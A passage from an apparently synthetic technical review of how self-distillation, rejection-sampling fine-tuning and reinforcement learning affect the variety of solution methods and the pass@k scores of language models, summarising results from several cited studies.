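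They didn't study teachers that receive error messages. An error message points to a fault in the student's own attempt without presenting a competing method, so it might do less harm to rare answers. Hübotter and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback on programming problems. Accuracy was 39.9 per cent with only the output from running the code, 42.6 with only a correct solution and 48.3 with both.

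They also warn that showing only solutions reduces diversity, but their figures for the trained student don't support this. The student's average entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the next token, was 0.41 with solutions only and 0.40 with the program output only. It was clearly lower, at 0.23, only when the prompt also contained the student's original attempt.

Entropy is a poor guide to the number of methods. On the science questions, self-distilled models had higher entropy than GRPO models but a lower pass@16. High entropy can even be a sign of failure. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) reports that in training runs with multi-turn agents, entropy rose from 0.009 to 1.27 within 12 steps while the reward fell to zero. According to the paper, the student couldn't match the teacher's targets without the teacher's information, so it spread its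 probability over useless tokens.

### Soft targets along the human answer

Zhu and colleagues, whose measurements of SFT on tool calls appear in the first section, proposed Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD) to preserve the probability of plausible alternatives. As in SDFT, the teacher's prompt contains the human demonstration, but the student generates no text during training. Instead, the teacher and student both receive the demonstration's earlier tokens, as in SFT, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token by minimizing the forward divergence. Where SFT gives the demonstrated token a target probability of one, GCD might give it 0.55 and divide the rest among alternatives.

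The next table gives the average probabilities at the positions where the wording was fairly open.

| | Original model | After SFT | After GCD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated token | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Five tokens the original model ranked highest | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

GCD leaves these five tokens with twice as much probability as SFT does, but they still lose nearly nine tenths of their original probability. The student ends up further from the original model than the teacher in the last column is. Zhu and colleagues say this happens because the teacher follows the student during training, so the target moves towards the demonstration.

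Many of these alternatives are only paraphrases. GCD could preserve some chance of the student starting a different method if the teacher still gives some probability to the token where that method departs from the demonstration. But training provides no examples of how the method continues after that token. For the invented question, the student would practise only method B and would at best keep some chance of starting A or C.

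Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether this leads to more varied answers. They scored the new tasks by greedy decoding, which produces one answer per question, so the results measure only accuracy. GCD was slightly more accurate than SFT, by 0.6 to 1.8 points on average across four models. On tool calls with the three-billion-parameter model, it scored 66.3 per cent against 60.8 for SFT. Spreading a little probability evenly over all tokens gained at most about three points over SFT on the same task, which suggests that it matters which alternatives the teacher keeps. The evidence that GCD preserves alternatives comes from the token probabilities of one model on about 200 training prompts.

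In the same comparison, SDFT lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 48.0 to 41.4 per cent. Models trained with SDFT also learned very little from recent news stories, scoring at most about 10 per cent, while those trained with SFT scored 35 or more. Zhu and colleagues think this is because a student that knows nothing about a subject writes mostly wrong answers, on which the teacher's probabilities are unreliable. Shenfeld and colleagues had reported the opposite for facts about recent disasters, with 89 per cent for SDFT and 80 for SFT, so the result seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

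### When self-distillation makes reasoning worse

A model can also lose the ability to change its approach within a single answer. Current reasoning models often write "wait" or "alternatively" and then try something else. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that most of this behavior disappears when the prompt contains a correct solution. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 problems that it could solve only some of the time. Without a solution in the prompt, its answers averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 words like "wait". With a full solution, they averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such words.

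In an experiment directly relevant to RFT, Kim and colleagues then made two sets of 800 correct answers, one written without help and the other with the solution in the prompt. They fine-tuned the model on each set separately, without showing it the solutions. The second set resembles the hinted reasoning in STaR.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8% | 37.9% | 92.2% |
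| Correct answers written without help | 51.0% | 40.0% | 90.9% |
| Correct answers written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 65.5% |

Every answer in both sets was correct, so a verifier that checks only the result would have accepted them all. But training on the second set taught the model to write as if it had been given the solution, and it then did much worse on problems where it hadn't. This danger is separate from the risk that hints can help flawed reasoning pass the verifier.

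Training with SDPO had a similar effect. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by about 40 per cent when the teacher's prompt contained the full solution, while GRPO raised it from 54.7 to 56.0 per cent. The fall was smaller when the prompt contained the final write-up without the long reasoning before it.

To test whether the missing words caused the damage, Kim and colleagues trained another model with GRPO and penalised ten words that express uncertainty. Its answers became shorter and less accurate, though the damage was smaller than with SDPO. They didn't count methods, so we can't say how many valid ones the models lost. But a model that rarely reconsiders has to pick a workable method at the start, so losing the alternatives does more harm.

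Hübotter and colleagues had found shorter answers and higher accuracy with the same algorithm. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the questions. The chemistry questions in the earlier work were of only six types, and the programming set had 131 problems. Kim and colleagues trained on about 14,000 mathematics problems and tested on problems of other kinds. When they varied the number of training questions for Qwen3-8B, SDPO learned quickly with up to 128 questions and made answers as much as eight times shorter. With 512 questions, it scored lower than GRPO even on the training problems.

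## What training on own answers gains and loses in tests

Training a model on its own verified answers should work better than SFT on human demonstrations if those answers contain something the demonstrations lack. Singh and colleagues found that it worked better for Google's PaLM 2 models, which are now several generations old. Their method, ReST-EM, raised accuracy on MATH by 5.9 points for a small PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for the larger PaLM 2-L. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. SFT on the human solutions helped much less, especially with PaLM 2-L.

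In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of RFT disappeared in the larger models. Singh and colleagues' larger model still gained, perhaps because they sampled from base models that hadn't yet trained on the human solutions. But they also used harder questions and different models, which could explain the gain instead.

### Own answers against human answers

The comparison with SFT was uneven, because ReST-EM trained on up to ten answers per question and SFT on one. Singh and colleagues therefore took the roughly 5,000 MATH questions that the model had solved at least once. For each question, they trained one copy of the model on the human solution and another on a randomly chosen correct solution from the model. The copy trained on the model's own solutions did better.

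The full method improved accuracy further on the same questions. It used more solutions per question and three rounds of training instead of one, so either change could have caused the improvement.

Another experiment compared repeated rounds with a single larger batch. PaLM 2-L scored 41.0 per cent on MATH after two rounds and 41.9 after three. With one round and three times as many solutions per question, it scored 40.3 per cent.

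In the invented example, tripling the samples from 32 to 96 would raise the chance of finding method C from 80 to 99 per cent. If the improvement came mainly from finding more of the base model's methods, the single large batch should have done well. Repeated rounds may have done better because the improved model could solve new questions. But the difference is only 1.6 points, and Singh and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their runs and measure random variation. In a separate test, accuracy fell slightly when they used 4,000 questions instead of 2,000, so the variation may not be negligible.

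On APPS, nearly all of the improvement came in the first round, and further rounds lowered scores on both APPS and HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting. APPS had about a third as many training problems as MATH.

### Different methods or familiar wording

Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns better from its own solutions because they resemble what it would normally write. Familiar wording could provide this benefit even if every solution used the same method as the human one.

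A model can also benefit from training on another model's solutions. A smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from one PaLM 2-L solution per question than from human solutions, even though the human set covered more questions. The two models belong to the same family and probably word their solutions similarly, so this result doesn't show whether the advantage came from the wording or the solution methods.

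A clearer case is a task with little room for different methods. In *Selective Self-Rehearsal*, Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 to answer questions from a document, or to say when the document doesn't contain the answer. They trained on the model's own response if a judging model accepted it, and on the human response otherwise.

The model assigned a much higher probability to its own wording than to an equivalent human answer, as with the two Python functions in the first section. For a question about car insurance, it gave its own answer a log-probability of −2.4 and the human answer −109.9.

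The selective method, which trains on the model's own wording where possible, preserved much more of the model's general ability than SFT did. After training on one of the two datasets, the average score on four general benchmarks fell by 16.7 points with SFT and 2.3 with the selective method. On GSM8K alone, the losses were 31.0 and 5.8 points. Human graders, using a scale from 0 to 4, scored the two models about equally on questions from the training dataset, at 3.03 for SFT and 2.95 for the selective method. On an unfamiliar dataset, SFT scored 1.83, the selective method 2.78 and the original model 2.47. The graders marked only 50 answers per dataset, but the difference between the two methods on the unfamiliar dataset is large.

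The same IBM group extended the method to mathematics and programming. In their 2025 version, S3FT, the model first writes one answer to each question. If the answer passes a check, it becomes the training target. If not, the model rewrites the human answer in its own words, and this version becomes the target if it passes the check. If it also fails, the human answer is the target.

Gupta and colleagues compared S3FT with SFT and an earlier method in which the model only rewrites human answers. The last column gives the average score on four general benchmarks after training on GSM8K.

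| Training | GSM8K | MBPP (Python) | Reading comprehension | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 22.2% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| SFT on human answers | 53.4% | 32.8% | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| Rewritten human answers | 54.8% | 35.8% | 67.1% | 61.2% |
| S3FT | 56.9% | 39.4% | 67.1% | 62.1% |

The third row helps to separate wording from method, because a rewritten answer presumably keeps the human method. Rewriting alone gave 1.4 points of S3FT's 3.5-point advantage over SFT on GSM8K, 3.0 of its 6.6 points on MBPP and all of its advantage on reading comprehension. Wording therefore seems to account for at least two fifths of the benefit. The rest could come from different methods, but wording may explain some of it too, because the model's own answers are probably closer to its usual wording than its rewrites are.

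The reading-comprehension scores are less reliable than the others. The judge was the same Mistral model that the group trained, and it may favour answers written in its own style. Its judgements matched people's on 86 per cent of 200 answers.

S3FT can teach a valid alternative, but only in place of the demonstration. On the invented question, if the model's one attempt uses its most likely valid method, A, the training set contains A instead of B and still leaves out C and D. About half of the GSM8K training targets were the model's own answers, 42 per cent were rewritten human answers and 8 per cent were unchanged human answers.

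A test with one answer per question can show which single answer is better to learn from, but not whether adding a second method helps. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same number of its own answers, with one method per question for the first copy and several for the second. The nearest evidence, from earlier sections, is that Yuan and colleagues' gains followed the number of distinct solutions more closely than the number of correct ones, and that Ni and colleagues' store of extra solutions raised pass@k.

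### Whether the trained model solves more problems than its base

A model could beat SFT and still have lost solutions that the base model could find. Singh and colleagues checked for this by comparing a model trained with ReST-EM to the base PaLM 2-L, and the trained model had higher pass@k at every k they tested. With a majority vote over 64 samples, it scored 48.8 per cent on MATH, compared with 44.0 for the base model. Its lead was usually largest with one attempt, so the base model might overtake it at a larger k than they tested.

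Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this with online reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. Both received the same prompts, without worked examples, and made up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

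The trained models scored higher with one or a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the seven-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

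Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems and measured it at several points.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

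On new problems, the first 150 steps of training raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point, while the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, three finished slightly above the base model at pass@256 on these problems. The amount of narrowing therefore depends heavily on how long training lasts.

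Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, measured by entropy. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, although a base model with hundreds of attempts may reach some right answers by chance. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, at least one solution had sound reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On the 2024 AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, after they left out one unclear case. These hand-checked samples were small, but they also found the same crossover on programming problems, where a wrong program rarely passes every test by chance.

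### Counting gains and losses question by question

Average pass@k can hide changes in which problems a model solves, because a model that gains ten problems and loses ten others keeps the same score. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore records which questions each model solved at least once, using thousands of attempts per question for most of the mathematics tests.

| Trained model | Solved before and after training | Newly solved | No longer solved |
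|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Each model still solved at least 93 per cent of the questions its starting model had solved, but each lost more questions than it gained. Sampling the same model twice would also produce some gains and losses, because a rare success may appear in one batch and not the other, but these gains and losses should be equally common. The difference between 16 gains and 23 losses in the last row could easily be chance, while the difference between 48 and 175 could not.

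ProRL's developers designed it for long training that keeps exploring new answers. On a set of difficult graph-colouring puzzles, it solved 96 per cent on the first attempt, compared with 12 per cent for its starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved every puzzle, so training had made the model much more reliable at finding answers it could already reach. On a task of counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28 per cent with one attempt, compared with 4 per cent for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30 per cent and the starting model scored 40 per cent. ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts on three other kinds of puzzle, so training does appear to have produced some new abilities.

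Wu, Xuan and colleagues warn that checking only final answers can affect these counts, since even rare false acceptances can matter over thousands of attempts. Unlike Yue and colleagues, they didn't read the solutions.

### Replies to the narrowing result

One reply is that researchers stopped training too soon. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training has two stages. The first raises the probability of answers that already do well and may narrow the model's range. The second, which comes with longer training, encourages exploration and can widen that range.

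The measurements in *The Invisible Leash* don't follow this order. During 300 steps of training, the number of problems a 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve in 256 attempts rose for a while on two of six benchmarks, then fell below its starting value. On Olympiad-level problems, pass@256 dropped from 88.0 to 79.7 per cent. The number might recover in a much longer run, so these results don't rule out a second stage. But ProRL, which was trained for far longer than usual, still lost more solvable questions than it gained.

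Another reply, from *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), is that ordinary RLVR stays within the base model's limits because the model produces no correct samples to reinforce on questions just beyond them. The paper proposes a curriculum, which generally means choosing or ordering training questions so that the model can learn in stages.

Polu and colleagues' proof experiments support this reply, because training on easier inequalities let their model prove a few that search alone had not proved. Lean checked every step of the proofs, so the model can't have succeeded by guessing a final answer.

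Answers from outside the model can also widen its range. Yue and colleagues found that a seven-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT on the solutions in a mathematics dataset, and another with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on the same dataset. With one attempt on Minerva, the DAPO model scored 40.8 per cent and the SFT model 36.0. With 256 attempts, the SFT model scored 66.9 per cent, the base model 63.2 and the DAPO model 55.2.

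This SFT result differs from the decline described in the first section, which Chen and colleagues measured in a model that learned to write only a final answer. Here the dataset supplied whole solutions, which can introduce methods that the base model rarely used.

### How far the results apply to RFT

RFT shares the main limitation of online reinforcement learning, which is that the model learns nothing from questions where none of its sampled solutions is correct. RFT fine-tunes with the SFT loss but on the model's own solutions, so the good result for SFT on outside solutions may not carry over.

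Online training draws fresh samples after every update, which lets the most likely of several correct answers to a question gain probability relative to the others. RFT fits a fixed filtered set, which in the ideal case preserves the ratios between those answers (see the section on weighting). One or two rounds of RFT should therefore reduce the variety of a model's answers less than hundreds of online updates would. RFT with many short rounds is closer to online training.

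Zeng and colleagues' results fit this pattern. ReST-EM roughly matched SFT at pass@32, while online RFT with the same answer check fell below SFT. Singh and colleagues also used few rounds, restarted from the base model and capped the number of answers per question, and their trained model stayed ahead of the base model. However, a direct comparison from October 2026 found that a simple version of RFT could lower coverage on hard problems even in a single short run.

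### What pass@k leaves out

Pass@k is a poor measure of whether a model has lost solution methods. For one problem, it depends only on the total probability of a correct answer, regardless of how many methods the model uses to reach one. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, call this a structural limitation because drawing more samples doesn't remove it.

They point to a measure called UCC@k, from another research group, as one partial solution. It groups correct answers by meaning and adds up the chance of finding each group:

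$$\sum_c \left[1-(1-P_c)^k\right]$$

Here P_c is the probability of a correct answer from group c. If each group is one method, the sum is the average number of valid methods found in k attempts. The next table gives this sum for the invented question with ten attempts. The second row adds a model that uses only B and makes mistakes half the time.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | Valid methods found in 10 attempts |
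|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 99.9% | 2.2 |
| Uses only B, right half the time | 50% | 99.9% | 1.0 |
| After SFT on B, at convergence | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| After one ideal round of RFT | 100% | 100% | 2.6 |
| After online training to 90% correct | 90% | almost 100% | 1.6 |

Pass@k is the same in the first two rows at every k, although one model has four valid methods and the other has one. At ten attempts, it is also nearly the same in the last three rows. The sum does distinguish them, as long as the grouping doesn't count rewordings as separate methods.

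### A direct comparison of RFT and GRPO

Rath and colleagues tested whether pass@k misses such differences in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 GSM8K problems that it solved in some but not all of eight attempts. For RFT, they kept only the shortest correct answer to each problem. They ran each method three times with different random seeds, then sampled 32 answers to each of 100 new problems at temperature 1.

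| Measure | RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy | +0.028 | −0.055 |
| Change in number of different final answers per problem | +0.56 | −1.30 |
| Share of three-word sequences that are unique, correct solutions only | 0.512 | 0.436 |
| pass@1 | 57.1% | 63.4% |
| pass@8 | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| pass@32 | 97.2% | 96.9% |

The first two measures moved in opposite directions in every run. But pass@k with 8 or 32 attempts did not differ reliably between the methods. The test could have missed a difference of two or three points, so their coverage may still have differed.

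Each GSM8K problem has only one right answer, so a model that makes more mistakes will usually give more different final answers. This makes the number of different answers a misleading measure of variety here. When Rath and colleagues compared equal numbers of wrong answers, the difference between the two methods shrank to 2 or 3 per cent. Most of the apparent loss of variety under GRPO therefore came from its higher accuracy.

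The third measure is better because it uses only correct solutions. GRPO's solutions had 15 per cent fewer unique three-word sequences, and the difference was still 14 per cent when all solutions were cut to the same length. Because of a logging error, these figures come from only two of the three runs. Rath and colleagues compared only the trained models on this measure, so the results don't show whether RFT preserved the original variety.

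Three-word sequences measure wording, and two solutions can use different words for the same calculation. The equation lists that Yuan and colleagues used come closer to measuring the solution method, at least for arithmetic.

RFT did less well on harder problems. Rath and colleagues tested the models on 100 problems from the two most difficult levels of MATH500. RFT scored 3 to 3.5 points below the starting model with one, two or four attempts. GRPO showed no reliable change, although its estimated scores were also below the starting model's at every k. RFT also scored slightly below the starting model on GSM8K, even at pass@1.

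In this experiment, RFT produced more varied output but solved fewer hard problems. Keeping only the shortest answer to each question may have contributed to the drop, because it removes longer methods and leaves a single target. Singh and colleagues kept up to ten answers and trained much larger models, and their model improved at every k. Rath and colleagues used a single small starting model, so their result doesn't settle how RFT behaves in general.

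### Refinement that raises pass@k

Revising failed attempts may help a model reach answers that it seldom writes in one go. In *Self-Trained Verification*, Wu and Raghunathan also trained the model that writes the solutions to use feedback from their trained verifier, which doesn't see a reference solution. The model attempted a problem, revised its work after each criticism and earned a reward if the final version was correct.

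They began with a version of Qwen3-8B that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. After they trained it with feedback, its accuracy when tested without feedback rose from 36.7 to 47.7 per cent on hard problems and from 10.7 to 14.7 per cent on the hardest ones, which the original Qwen3-8B had failed in all 32 attempts. The same amount of further ordinary training gave no improvement.

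A version that criticised its own work, without a specially trained verifier, also raised its first-attempt accuracy across both sets, from 23.7 to 29.8 per cent. The version with the trained verifier reached 31.2 per cent. Most of the gain in first attempts therefore didn't require reference solutions, although the reward still depended on known final answers.

Pass@k generally rose over the first ten rounds of revision. At larger values of k it eventually peaked, and it peaked later on harder problems. If revision had only made the model repeat the answers it already gave most often, pass@k at large k would probably have fallen from the start.

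Each revised attempt takes more computation than a single answer, which explains part of the increase. Wu and Raghunathan accounted for this in a separate accuracy test that compared revision with drawing more independent answers and using the verifier to choose one. Revision was more accurate for the original model and the model trained with feedback, but independent answers were more accurate for the model trained only with ordinary reinforcement learning, perhaps because it had never learned to use criticism.

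Whether the model keeps a valid alternative method depends largely on what the feedback asks it to change. If the feedback points out an arithmetic slip in a solution that uses method C, the model can fix the slip and keep the method. But the verifier learned by imitating a copy of itself that could see a reference solution, so its criticism might instead push the model towards the reference method, which would also raise pass@k.
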